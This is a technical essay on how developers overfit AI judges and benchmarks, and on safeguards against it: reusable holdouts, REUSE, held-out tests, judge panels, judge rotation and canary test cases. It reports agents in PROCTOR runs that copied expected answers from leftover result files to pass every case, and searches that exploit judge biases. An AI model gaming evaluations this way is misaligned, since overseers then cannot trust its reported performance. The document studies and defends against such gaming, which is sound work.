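Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout gives developers full access to one set of items and uses a hidden set only to check what they find in the open one. Its main procedure, Thresholdout, computes a candidate model's average score on both sets. If the averages differ by less than a threshold, such as one point, the developer gets the open set's average, which they already know. If the difference is larger, the developer gets the hidden set's average with random noise added, which uses one unit of a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the procedure stops returning results and the team needs new hidden items.

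For example, if a prompt passes 82% of the open questions and 81.5% of the hidden ones, the team is told 82% and learns only that its score on the open questions is close to the hidden score. If another prompt passes 86% of the open questions and 81% of the hidden ones, the team is told a number close to 81% and learns that it has overfitted the prompt to the open questions.

Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold, so a near miss reveals little. The noise follows the rules of differential privacy, a data protection method that ensures replacing any single item barely changes the probability of any reply. Developers can't tune a candidate to an individual question if that question has almost no visible effect on the replies.

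In theory, the number of candidates a team can check this way grows exponentially with the number of hidden items, but the number allowed to turn out overfitted grows only about as fast as the square of the number of hidden items. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this second limit as a drawback of the method. For a small team, the constants in the formula matter more. To check 100 candidates, allow ten failures and keep every reply within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence, the published formula requires about 55 million hidden items. Far fewer would probably work in practice, because the proof is loose, but a team with a few hundred questions can't rely on the guarantee.

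The open average can be any estimate, not just one from training data. For example, the support team could use its judge's average on the 200 questions it already reads and check that average against a hidden set.

Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler procedure, SparseValidate, which answers only yes-or-no questions about the hidden set, such as whether a candidate has overfitted. It limits the number of questions and the number of yes answers. The proof relies on counting every sequence of answers the developer could have received, and a recent method for self-improving systems uses the same kind of count.

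### Three sources of false promotion

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution), a method for loops in which an AI system repeatedly proposes changes and an evaluation decides which to keep. A promotion replaces the current system with a candidate. It is false if the candidate would not score higher than the current system on average over all tasks of the same kind. REUSE is meant to guarantee, at a confidence level the developer sets, that a whole run contains no false promotions.

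Sun and colleagues identify three causes of false promotions. Choosing the best of several candidates within a round favours those that scored well by luck. Testing over many rounds adds chances for an error. Both would happen even with new questions every time, and standard statistical corrections handle them by accounting for the number of tests. The third cause is adaptive dependence, in which results on the test questions influence later candidates. Standard corrections don't cover it because they assume that nobody used the test questions to design the candidates.

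REUSE handles adaptive dependence by restricting feedback. The evaluation questions stay hidden and never change. After each round, the developer learns which candidate, if any, was promoted, but doesn't see the scores or the failed questions. Developers can use separate development data however they like, including reading every answer. Withholding scores need not slow the search, since the agents that Bertran and colleagues restricted to one bit of feedback per attempt did as well as those that saw full scores.

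Suppose a team tests three candidates per round. Round one has four possible replies, because any one of the three may win or none may. The team then designs its next three candidates knowing only that reply about the hidden questions. Round two could therefore involve any of twelve comparisons, each of which would be a fair test on its own. REUSE requires enough evidence to make all twelve reliable at once, which covers the three that take place.

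For answers marked pass or fail, each comparison is a paired sign test. REUSE counts a win when the candidate passes a question that the current system fails, and a loss when the reverse happens. It ignores all other questions. If the candidate is no better than the current system, it wins each counted question with probability at most 1/2, so the probability of at least $w$ wins among $m$ counted questions is at most the probability of at least $w$ heads in $m$ fair coin tosses. A candidate qualifies if this bound is small enough. If several qualify, REUSE promotes the one with the largest gain.

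### The error budget for three candidates per round

The limit on that probability depends on how many comparisons could have taken place. In round $t$, after $p$ earlier promotions, each comparison receives an error budget of

$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,K^{p+1}\,\binom{t-1}{p}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the total risk the developer accepts and $K$ is the number of candidates per round. The binomial coefficient counts the ways to place $p$ promotions among the earlier rounds. The factor $K^p$ counts the possible winners of those promotions, and one more $K$ covers the candidates in the current round. The factors $t(t+1)$ and $(p+1)(p+2)$ shrink the budget as rounds and promotions increase. They shrink it fast enough that the total risk never exceeds $\alpha$, however long the run lasts.

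Suppose the support team accepts a 5% risk and tests three candidates per round on 200 hidden questions, and that a candidate and the current system get different marks on 40 of them. REUSE by default spends half of each comparison's budget on the sign test and half on a lower bound for the size of the improvement. The table gives the number of wins a candidate then needs:

| Round | Earlier promotions | Possible histories | Error budget per comparison | Wins needed out of 40 |
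|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 240 | 30 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 720 | 31 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 in 6,480 | 33 |
| 5 | 2 | 54 | 1 in 1,166,400 | 36 |

In round one, three comparisons, each allowed a 1 in 240 chance of a false positive, add up to a 1.25% risk. In round two, three possible comparisons at 1 in 720 and nine at 1 in 6,480 add another 0.56%. By round five, the candidate needs 36 wins against 4 losses, where an ordinary test at the 5% level would accept 26 wins. A 36–4 result would raise the pass rate by 16 points.

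Sun and colleagues prove that, for a class of threshold-based rules, a developer who sees only the decisions can eventually cause a false promotion unless the threshold rises at about the rate REUSE uses. For judges that give scores on a scale, they replace the sign test with a confidence bound on the average gain.

### How REUSE performed

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a classification task with known answers, predicting from geographical data whether a patch of forest has a particular type of tree cover. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed up to eight changes to the classifier in each of 200 rounds. They repeated the run with 30 random seeds, using evaluation sets of 2,000 and 10,000 examples, and estimated true gains on 50,000 other examples that never guided the search. The promotion counts below are for the smaller evaluation set:

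| Promotion rule | Promotions in 30 runs | False promotions | Final gain, 2,000 examples | Final gain, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best candidate if it scores higher | 390 | 75 | 7.04 points | 7.19 points |
| The same, but edit one of the four best systems so far | 429 | 89 | 6.72 points | 6.85 points |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 193 | 4 | 6.45 points | 7.23 points |
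| Divide the 5% equally among all 1,600 possible tests | 38 | 0 | 2.35 points | 6.90 points |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 points | 7.19 points |

False promotions fell from as much as 20.7% of all promotions to none, and REUSE finished within 0.04 percentage points of the best rule at both sizes. The table also shows that false promotions did little harm to final accuracy. Keeping whichever candidate scored higher led to 75 false promotions but the same final accuracy as REUSE. The worst of them lowered accuracy by 0.89 points, and later gains made up for such losses. In this experiment, REUSE mainly helped by letting developers know reliably which changes had improved accuracy.

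The search under REUSE also worked differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the promotion rule. It improved a draft on 20,000 development examples and submitted a candidate only when the development results were convincing. In a follow-up with ten new seeds, it used the hidden set about four times per run, while the other rules scored candidates on the evaluation set throughout the search. A stricter variant, which tested one candidate on the hidden set in every round, also made no false promotions, but with 2,000 examples it averaged only one promotion per run.

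Sun and colleagues checked whether the hidden test mattered by cutting the development set to 500 examples and deliberately letting weak candidates through. The hidden test then rejected all nine candidates that were not real improvements. Without it, the loop made six false promotions in ten runs, though final accuracy was about the same.

REUSE also needs large tests to detect small gains. The smallest improvement it can reliably detect is roughly

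$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the share of questions on which the two systems get different marks. In the round-five case above, with $d$ at 20%, detecting a gain of one point would take about 59,000 questions. If the two systems differed on only 2% of questions, it would take about 5,900. In a mature project, where real gains are often tenths of a point, a team with a few hundred questions would have to reject almost everything.

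### Judges that return several scores

The Ladder and REUSE both assume there is one score to improve, but many judges return several, such as separate ratings for accuracy, completeness and tone. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this can weaken the Ladder's protection, because a candidate can set a new record under one weighting of the criteria but not another.

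Suppose three candidates are submitted in turn, with error rates on two criteria of (10%, 90%), (40%, 40%) and (90%, 10%). If both criteria count equally, the second candidate has an average error rate of 40%, lower than the first candidate's 50%. If only the second criterion counts, the third candidate has an error rate of 10%, lower than the previous best of 40%. Each candidate is the best so far under some weighting, so a leaderboard that serves users with different priorities has to reveal something about all three.

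Allouah and Duchi calculated how many test items a leaderboard needs in the worst case if users can weight the criteria as they like. With a fixed number of criteria, the number of items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it does for a single score. Adding criteria increases the number of items exponentially, until it grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so that ten times as many submissions require about 3.2 times as many items. This happens with relatively few criteria, once their number is proportional to the logarithm of the number of submissions.

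Reporting only the winner of each comparison still lets developers work out a candidate's score. They can submit the candidate alongside a reference system with a known score, see which one wins, and repeat the comparison with other references until the candidate's score is clear.

They also attacked four real benchmarks using archived results, without running any models. For each benchmark, they picked two models with different strengths and built routers, which send each prompt to one of the two. Each router assigned prompts at random, so it could beat the average of the two models only by luck. They tried up to 32,768 routers, or 2,048 on LiveBench. A final router then sent each prompt to whichever model most of the lucky routers had chosen.

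In one condition, the leaderboard revealed a router's overall score only if it set a record. In the other, it revealed a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on one. The gap in the table measures how far the best published score differed from the best score on held-out questions. It is the largest such difference during the attack, at the 90th percentile of 250 trials. A false winner is a final router that ranked first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones:

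| Benchmark | Criteria | Gap with one score | Gap with several scores | False winners with one score | False winners with several scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 3.86 points | 6.36 points | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 7.22 points | 10.54 points | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2.00 points | 4.62 points | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 3.48 points | 11.93 points | 61.2% | 100% |
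| Average | | 4.14 points | 8.36 points | 48.5% | 95.2% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. The difference between the conditions comes from how much the leaderboard revealed. On HELM Lite, the rule based on records revealed almost nothing about the random routers, while the rule based on several scores revealed results for nearly 13,000 of them in an average trial. LiveBench is the biggest concern for the support team because its reused set had only 204 questions.

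Requiring a clear margin reduced false winners, but less when there were several scores. On HELM Capabilities, a half-point margin cut them from 56.0% to 8.4% with one score and from 93.2% to 66.8% with several. Much larger margins also hid real improvements. Allouah and Duchi propose a version of the Ladder for several criteria. It publishes noisy results only for candidates that clearly improve on all earlier ones under some weighting of the criteria, but it still needs far more test items as the number of criteria grows.

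Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in normal development, where teams don't submit thousands of random routers. But their result weakens the argument that reacting only to clear improvements makes reuse safe, which depends on developers agreeing about what counts as an improvement. If the support team's judge reports five ratings from its list of criteria, the team could justify almost any change by deciding afterwards that tone matters more than completeness. Fixing the weights before the first round and showing the team only the total would turn the five ratings back into one score.

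Written critiques reveal much more than ratings. The formula for a list of $M$ possible models, from the record of reused tests, gives a rough estimate of how many hidden questions a team needs. Suppose the team wants hidden scores to stay within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence, after ten rounds. If each round reveals only which of three candidates won, if any, the team needs about 3,500 hidden questions. It needs about 24,000 if each round reveals five ratings from 1 to 10 for one candidate, and about 2.3 million if each round reveals one 100-token critique. These are worst-case figures, and the last one is especially loose.

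Engineers still need critiques, because a comment that an answer omits the refund deadline points to a fault they can fix. Dividing the data as REUSE does lets the team read the judge's reasons on open questions while receiving only promotion decisions on hidden ones. The guarantee no longer holds if an engineer uses even one hidden failure to design the next prompt.

### Certified gains and judge bias

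The guarantees concern the average score that the same judge would give on new questions of the same kind. REUSE calls an improvement "genuine" if it raises this average, so a change that raises the judge's scores without making the answers better still counts as genuine. Sun and colleagues' forest data had correct answers, so their experiment couldn't reveal this problem.

A strict test may even pass a prompt that benefits from a judge's bias more readily than one that improves the answers. Suppose the support team uses one of the judges that strongly favoured markdown in Soumik's experiment, and a new prompt adds bullet points. The test counts a win whenever the judge prefers the new prompt's answer. If the judge prefers bullet points 90% of the time, the prompt would win 36 of 40 comparisons on average, enough to pass even the round-five test in the table. A prompt that makes answers slightly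 more helpful and wins 24 of 40 would fail in round one.

The Gaussian model similarly implies that removing all the noise from the mature project's scores would leave the balance between bias and quality unchanged, so most of an average certified gain would still be bias. Exposing that bias requires an evaluator that doesn't share the judge's preferences, such as human raters or perhaps a different judge whose scores never guide development.

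## Safeguards that add or change evaluators

A team can find or reduce a judge's bias by using tests or judges that never guided development, using a panel of judges, switching to a new judge from time to time, or adding checks by people and exact rules. These safeguards help more when the new evaluators' errors differ more from the original judge's.

### Tests kept out of development

The Allen Institute for AI tried this with Tülu 3, a family of open models it released in late 2024. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes two suites of tests covering the same skills. The developers used the first suite to choose data mixes, training methods and settings, and did not look at scores on the second while they worked. Afterwards they ran both suites on models saved after each stage of post-training. The table shows how far scores moved, in points, between the first stage, where the model learns from example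 answers, and the final model. The two models have 8 and 70 billion parameters:

| Skill | Development test | Unseen test | 8B, development | 8B, unseen | 70B, development | 70B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | GPQA | +2.3 | +3.8 | +4.2 | +4.7 |
| Reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard | AGIEval | −1.9 | +3.1 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| Mathematics | MATH | DeepMind Mathematics | +12.2 | +3.1 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
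| Coding | HumanEval | BigCodeBench | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.5 | +9.4 |
| Following instructions | IFEval | IFEval-OOD | +9.6 | +6.7 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Most gains carried over, but most of the gains in mathematics did not. The developers traced part of that difference to format. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. The models also used LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics, where it often interfered with their reasoning and caused errors in the software that extracted their answers.

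These changes mix the effects of training with those of selection, so a second experiment gives better evidence about selection. The developers retrained the first-stage 8B model four times, leaving out one source of data each time. Without the synthetic prompts written from the viewpoint of invented personas, the score fell from 72.8% to 53.6% on IFEval, which covers 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check. On IFEval-OOD, which the developers built from 52 new kinds, the model scored 18.0% without the persona data and 17.6% with it. A team that used only IFEval would have credited the persona data with a 19-point improvement in following instructions, when the improvement was confined to instructions like those in IFEval. All four reduced mixes did at least as well on IFEval-OOD as the mix the developers had chosen.

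Other developers' models also did much worse on the new instructions. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for example, scored 88.0% on IFEval but 34.5% on IFEval-OOD. As with the rebuilt image tests, some of that drop may reflect harder instructions, so its size may overstate the overfitting. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced a larger unseen benchmark, IFBench, and concluded that most models overfit a small set of constraints. According to *LIFT* (2026), the IFBench release also included a training set that reuses the benchmark's checking programs as rewards. A developer who trains on that set can no longer treat IFBench as fully independent evidence.

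Exact rules scored all of those tests. The one comparison in *Tulu 3* that involves AI judges is harder to interpret. On AlpacaEval 2, a development test, Tülu 3 70B won 49.8% of its comparisons and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct won 33.4%. On HREF, an unseen test with human-written reference answers, Llama led by 45.6% to 42.3%, and the 8B models showed the same reversal. The developers suggest that the two tests contain different tasks. The judge may also matter, because HREF relied mainly on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which could favour answers in its own family's style. The developers had picked it because it agreed with people more often than the other judges they tried. HREF's scoring matched the majority of human raters 69.4% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. The reversal could therefore mean that development had fitted AlpacaEval's judge, or that HREF's judge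 had its own biases.

Tülu 3 had no unseen safety test, so nobody can tell how much its safety scores reflect fitting to the six benchmarks that produced them.

The institute also held out tests for its OLMo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the developers did not run the held-out tests before release and that gains on the development tests largely carried over to the held-out ones. It urges all developers to declare which tests they monitor. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a suite of 43 tasks for pretraining decisions, plus four held-out benchmarks.

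Those four include DeepMind Mathematics and MMLU-Pro, which were unseen tests for Tülu 3, and BIG-Bench Hard, which had guided Tülu 3's development. A test counts as held-out only for a particular project. The institute's researchers had already published an analysis of why their models failed on DeepMind Mathematics, and they could apply what they learned to the next project without running the test again.

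### How a held-out judge gets used up

Suppose the support team develops with one judge and keeps a second in reserve. If the team scores its final candidate with the second judge and ships it whatever the result, that score doesn't influence the product. The score may still reflect biases that the two judges share, but the team hasn't selected for biases specific to the second judge.

If the team brings five finalists to the second judge and ships the one that scores highest, it is selecting on the second judge's scores, so the winner's score is inflated like any other winning score. In the mature project from the theory section, the standard deviation is 0.2 for quality and 0.7 for bias. The top scorer of the five would lead the average finalist by 0.85 points on the second judge's scale, even with unlimited questions. About 0.78 points of that lead would come from the second judge's bias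 and 0.06 from quality.

A bad score from the second judge has a similar effect if it sends the engineers back to the prompt, because the next candidate then depends on that score. One pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, so a single veto reduces the judge's independence only slightly. After ten vetoes, each followed by a redesign, the second judge has become a development judge that gives slow feedback. Chen and colleagues' hidden benchmark lost some of its independence in this way once they used it to choose among the leading methods.

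Teams can limit how often they look at evaluation scores by deciding in advance when to look and what to do with the result. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) monitored four benchmarks throughout training and ran the rest once, after all experiments were finished. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), on models that write code for drawing diagrams, used 150 examples to choose checkpoints and scored another 945 only after settling on the checkpoint and how to run it. Keeping the larger set for the single look makes the final figure precise but the choices along the way noisier. At a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is 4.1 points with 150 examples and 1.6 with 945.

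A project that lasts for years needs more than one held-out evaluation. The team could reserve several judges, use a new one at each major release, and make it available for development afterwards. It could also check only whether a candidate meets a threshold fixed beforehand, and log every decision that a held-out result changed.

Developers should ration their use of the held-out judge, but not the comments that engineers work from. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tuned the prompt of an agent that searches for sources and writes answers with citations. When the judges gave separate feedback on each criterion, the gains carried over to 120 held-out tasks. When the researchers combined the feedback into one score, the tuned prompt did worse on those tasks than the original, although each result averages only two runs.

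The same work rescored 12 held-out tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, a model from a different company than the judges that had guided the search. The gain was 0.129 under the new judge and 0.069 under the old ones, so it did not depend on the preferences of one company's models. One researcher had labelled 48 citations without seeing the judges' decisions. The new judge matched those labels at least as often as the old judges did, and the old judges were more lenient where they differed from the new one. A sample that small could miss a modest preference shared by both companies' models.

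### What a panel of judges can average away

A panel seems to offer a cheaper defence, since a candidate that pleases one judge by accident is less likely to please five. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much protection this gives when the judges' errors are correlated. Suppose each of $J$ judges has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The error of the panel's average score then has variance

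$$\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{J}$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, while the first stays the same however many judges the team adds. Dividing $\sigma^2$ by this variance gives the number of independent judges that would do as well, called the effective number of judges:

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. A hundred would be equivalent to 1.66, and no number of them could be equivalent to more than 1.67.

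In the mature project, replacing the single judge with a panel of five would reduce the standard deviation of bias from 0.7 to 0.58. Each round of selection would then add about eight times as much bias as quality, instead of twelve times.

Afrin and Shihab also bound how far a search can exploit the remaining error. Let $v$ be the variance of the panel's error and suppose its tails are no heavier than a bell curve's. The chance that any one candidate's error exceeds $t$ is then at most $e^{-t^2/2v}$, so the chance that any of $K$ candidates exceeds it is at most $K$ times that. This total stays small until $t$ falls to about $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. Apart from any offset that applies equally to every candidate, the average overstatement of the winner's quality is at most

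$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

With 30 candidates, the bound is 1.83 points for a single judge with a bias of 0.7 and 1.51 for the panel of five. On average, the selected candidate's quality is below that of the truly best candidate by at most twice the bound.

The result extends to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the panel's errors stay centred on zero and light-tailed for each new candidate, whatever the search has already found. A prompt optimizer breaks that condition once it finds a phrase that inflates the panel's scores, because every later candidate can use the phrase. The bound therefore suits choosing among finished checkpoints better than a long series of redesigns.

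### Why agreement proves little

Afrin and Shihab prove that agreement among judges cannot rule out an error they share. If three judges each give answer A an 8 and answer B a 6, the answers may deserve those scores, or both may deserve a 6 and every judge may overrate A by two points because it has bullet points. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can tell the cases apart. In general, adding any pattern to the true quality of the answers and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

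Disagreement among judges can fall as the panel's error grows. For five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, the expected disagreement within the panel is $0.32\sigma^2$. If the correlation were 0.9, disagreement would fall by three quarters, while the variance of the panel's error would rise by about a third. A team that dropped contested questions and trusted the unanimous ones would keep the cases where a shared bias goes undetected.

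An outside measure of quality can reveal the shared error, but mistakes in that measure distort the result. Suppose the support team audits its five judges by subtracting one person's rating from each judge's score. If that person underrates an answer, all five judges appear to overrate it, so noise in the rating looks like shared judge error. With a judge bias of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.6 and rating noise of 0.6 points, the audit would find a correlation of 0.77, and the panel would seem equivalent to 1.2 judges instead of 1.5.

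Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to use two anchors. The team computes each judge's errors against each anchor separately, then takes the covariance between the two sets. If the anchors' mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors, they cancel and the true covariance remains. In simulations where the correct value was 0.625, the estimates were within 0.002 of it at every noise level. The method works best with anchors of different kinds, such as an exact check and a human rating, because two raters who both like long answers would count length as quality.

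### What audits of real panels found

The audits on real models used small reward models as judges. In one, panels of four judges drawn from three model families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. When the highest-scoring of 32 answers was selected, these panels overstated its quality by 0.80 and 0.69 points for two small generators, compared with 1.19 and 1.27 for a single judge. The quality of the selected answers improved by less than the overstatement fell, and the audit did not compare the panels question by question.

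A second audit tested all 31 panels that can be formed from five judges on school mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each problem from a very weak model. For 44 of the 120 test questions, at least one of the 32 answers was correct. The average of all five judges picked a correct answer for 12 questions, and the best single judge did so for 9. No other way of combining the judges, including using the lowest score or weighting judges by their measured errors, clearly beat the plain average. Panels mainly reduced how much the winning score exaggerated quality.

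Afrin and Shihab tried to turn the two-anchor method into a guarantee for these mathematics problems, with exact answers as one anchor. The guarantee held but was uninformative, because 80 pairs of answers were far too few. They estimate that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs. They also compared two reward models as possible anchors. The models' scores agreed only moderately on school mathematics problems (rank correlation 0.42) and were weakly negatively correlated on open-ended prompts (−0.21).

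These judges are weaker than the ones developers use now, but evidence on stronger models is similar. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli in which the votes of nine frontier judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes. By the formula above, that implies an average correlation of roughly 0.44.

### Replacing the judge between rounds

Another option is to change the judge during the project. One reason to do so is that a judge can become less accurate as the models it grades improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained nine judges on older models' answers to competition mathematics problems and tested them on answers from stronger models. Every judge became less accurate, by 0.9 to 6.2 points, and retraining on the stronger models' answers improved every judge, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The experiment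 covered small models trained as judges, not large general models that a team prompts without further training.

A second reason is to stop a search from favoring agents that suit one judge's quirks. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, describe a search in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the judges evolve alongside them. The search runs in epochs, and a single frozen judge scores every agent within each epoch. During the epoch, the search also creates challenger judges and tests them on a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as proofs that people had graded. At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces the current judge only if it does better on those cases, by a cautious estimate that allows for luck. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old judge.

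On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, the system's best coding agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, and the best agent from an otherwise similar search passed 75.0%. This gap is very little evidence that changing judges helps. The comparison search had no code reviewer to guide it, so the gap combines the effect of adding a reviewer with the effects of improving and replacing one. The pass rates in this comparison are also all consistent with 112 scored attempts per agent, which would mean 92 passes against 84, a difference of about 1.3 standard errors. The system's agent did also lead when both agents ran with more reasoning effort.

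The experiment on writing scientific papers comes closer to a test of replacement, because the comparison search also had a reviewer but kept it fixed. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers from the writer that evolved with changing reviewers and 21.8% from the writer with a fixed one, for about the same search cost. Without the one panel reviewer that came from the group's own system, the rates were 42.0% and 25.7%. Individual reviewers accepted between 1% and 64% of the same writer's papers, and no people rated any of the papers. The changing reviewers may have led to better papers or only to papers that AI reviewers accept more often.

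Iacob and colleagues also used replacement to correct a known bias. A reviewer from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. After each replacement, the search rewarded new reviewers for rejecting the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and judged 80% of the human papers with known decisions correctly. This method treats every AI-written paper the old reviewer accepted as a mistake, which will bias new reviewers against AI-written papers if some of those papers deserve acceptance.

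None of these comparisons isolates the effect of rotation. A direct test would run the same search twice, once with a single judge and once with equally accurate judges taking turns, and have people rate both results. Under the Gaussian model, ten rounds with one judge in the mature project add 4.7 points of that judge's bias. If judges' biases have a correlation of 0.6, a judge the team has never used would overrate the result by 0.6 × 4.7, or 2.8 points. After ten rounds with ten different judges, an unused judge would overrate the result by the same 2.8 points. Rotation would keep biases specific to one judge from building up, but shared biases would accumulate as quickly as before.

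The order in which developers use judges may also matter. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* reports that prompts tuned to a lenient judge transferred better to a strict judge than prompts tuned to a strict judge did to a lenient one. This suggests that a team planning to switch judges should start with the lenient one.

Whenever a judge is replaced, scores from before and after the change no longer share a scale. A rise from 7.9 to 8.2 is not evidence of improvement if a different judge gave the 8.2. Replacing the judge can also change the ranking. *DramaGrow* (2026), a benchmark for auditing judges of serial drama, ran the same evaluation set-ups with different judge models. The rank correlations between the resulting orders were −0.19, 0.26 and 0.39 on three measures, though the pilot had only 25 pairs of dramas. In the Red Queen system,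 there was no fixed test for comparing paper writers across epochs, so Iacob and colleagues could name a best writer for each epoch but not for the whole run.

A team can put all scores back on one scale by saving every candidate's answers and rescoring them with the new judge. For the support team's twelve checkpoints, that would cost less than $20 each time the judge changes. Iacob and colleagues do less of this by rescoring old agents only when the search returns to them and by waiting longer before each replacement of the judge. If the wait doubles each time, all the rescoring takes at most twice as many evaluations as the search itself.

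### Checks that a judge cannot overrule

The replacement rule above depends on answers that no judge supplied. Human ratings are the most general source of such answers, and a small number of them can expose a large bias. Suppose the judge prefers the new support prompt in 75 of 100 comparisons. If customers have no real preference, they will choose the new prompt between 40 and 60 times in 95% of 100-comparison trials, so 100 human comparisons would show the gap clearly. Small gains take far more comparisons to detect, about 2,500 to distinguish a true preference of 52% from no preference. Human ratings therefore suit occasional checks on the judge better than the daily choice between near-equal candidates.

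When a program can test the result, it can check every candidate. Writing such programs is slow, so in *VeriEvolve*, Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026) had language models write them for 30 file-organization tasks. The models wrote a checking program for each task, kept it fixed while another process improved the agent, and revised it between rounds. The programs agreed with the benchmark's own verifiers on all 141 test cases that the system had invented, but on only 113 of 122 results that agents later produced.

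With the weaker of the two agents, the programs accepted 21 results, three of which were wrong. Li and colleagues identified the wrong results using the benchmark's verifiers, which were not available to the search. They fixed all three programs by comparing the wrong results with those of a stronger agent. A team without such verifiers would need another way to notice the errors.

Many products have no exact test for overall quality, but exact rules can still cover parts of the process. Wahi's field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes PROCTOR, a prompt-improvement system that enforces such rules. One model diagnoses failures, a second proposes a small change to the prompt, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews it. None of them can apply the change or read files. Before the Teacher sees a proposal, a program checks that it adds few examples, edits few instructions, doesn't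 tell the system to read files or run commands, and leaves the prompt in a readable format. The Teacher can't approve a change that the program has rejected. After applying a change, PROCTOR reruns the tests and restores the old prompt if the pass rate drops.

In roughly fifty rounds across ten sets of tests, these safeguards recorded 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
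| Change told the system to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Too many examples added | 2 |
| Scoring criteria replaced by a placeholder | 1 |
| System passed a case that nobody can honestly pass | 1 |

The Teacher had approved all six changes that lowered the pass rate, including one that took it from 88.9% to 33.3%, so its review of a proposal is weak evidence of how well the proposal will work. The count may overstate how well the mechanical checks worked, because it includes the emptied prompt, which Wahi elsewhere says only a person's audit caught.

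The safeguard in the last row came from an accident. One test case in a set of 47 contracts required the system to flag a full stop as a fatal violation, which no sensible reading would do. Several early runs still passed all 47 cases because the agents had found files of earlier results on the computer and copied the expected answers. In a clean environment without tools, the same system passed 68.1% of the cases. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose and calls them canaries. No honest system can pass a canary, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. Developers can use this method without knowing how a system cheats, although a careful cheat could deliberately fail the canary.

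Canaries catch systems that obtain the answers, but they would miss a prompt that merely matches the judge's preferences, because it would fail them just as an honest prompt does. PROCTOR's other rules are also weak against judge bias. For contract reviews with free-form answers, an AI judge decides whether each answer passes, so the rule that restores the old prompt when the pass rate drops depends on that judge's preferences. If a new prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, the pass rate would rise and the rule would keep the prompt. Wahi lists two judge errors as unsolved by mechanical means: ranking trivial faults above serious ones, and failing correct explanations that lack a standard phrase. The Teacher is open to the same pressure, because the model that writes the changes retains the Teacher's objections and gets up to three attempts to satisfy them.

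The vocabulary trick was visible because human reviewers had recorded whether each clause broke policy, so no judge was needed to score that part of the task. A team can look for a similar part of its own task. The support assistant's answers may have no exact score, but the team can check whether they state the correct refund deadline.

### Can any evaluator stay outside the system?

Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, argues that safeguards on the evaluator's side cannot last. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* (2026) applies this argument to search engines and to systems that write answers from retrieved documents. A study first confirms that an AI judge agrees with people about current systems. Developers then find that they can improve their systems by building in the judge's signal, for example to reorder search results, and the practice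 spreads. Soon most systems on the leaderboard contain something like the judge, and nobody notices that the ranking now measures how closely each one imitates it, because the scores still look healthy.

Dietz argues that panels, hidden labels, varied prompts and judges from other model families do not prevent this optimization, because developers can build anything they put in the evaluator into the system too, with the exception of human judgment. Dietz accepts that the improvements are real and hold up when people assess the results afterwards, and objects only to trusting the judge's scores once the systems have adapted to it. The paper proposes checking the judge against new human judgments of the current systems in every cycle.

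The mathematics of panels supports part of this. If judges share a preference, a system that satisfies one judge partly satisfies the others, even if its developers never use them. Dietz's claim about what developers could do is less decisive for a single company's held-out judge. Developers could train against that judge, but they haven't done so if its results never influence a decision. The only remaining danger is then the preferences it shares with the development judge.

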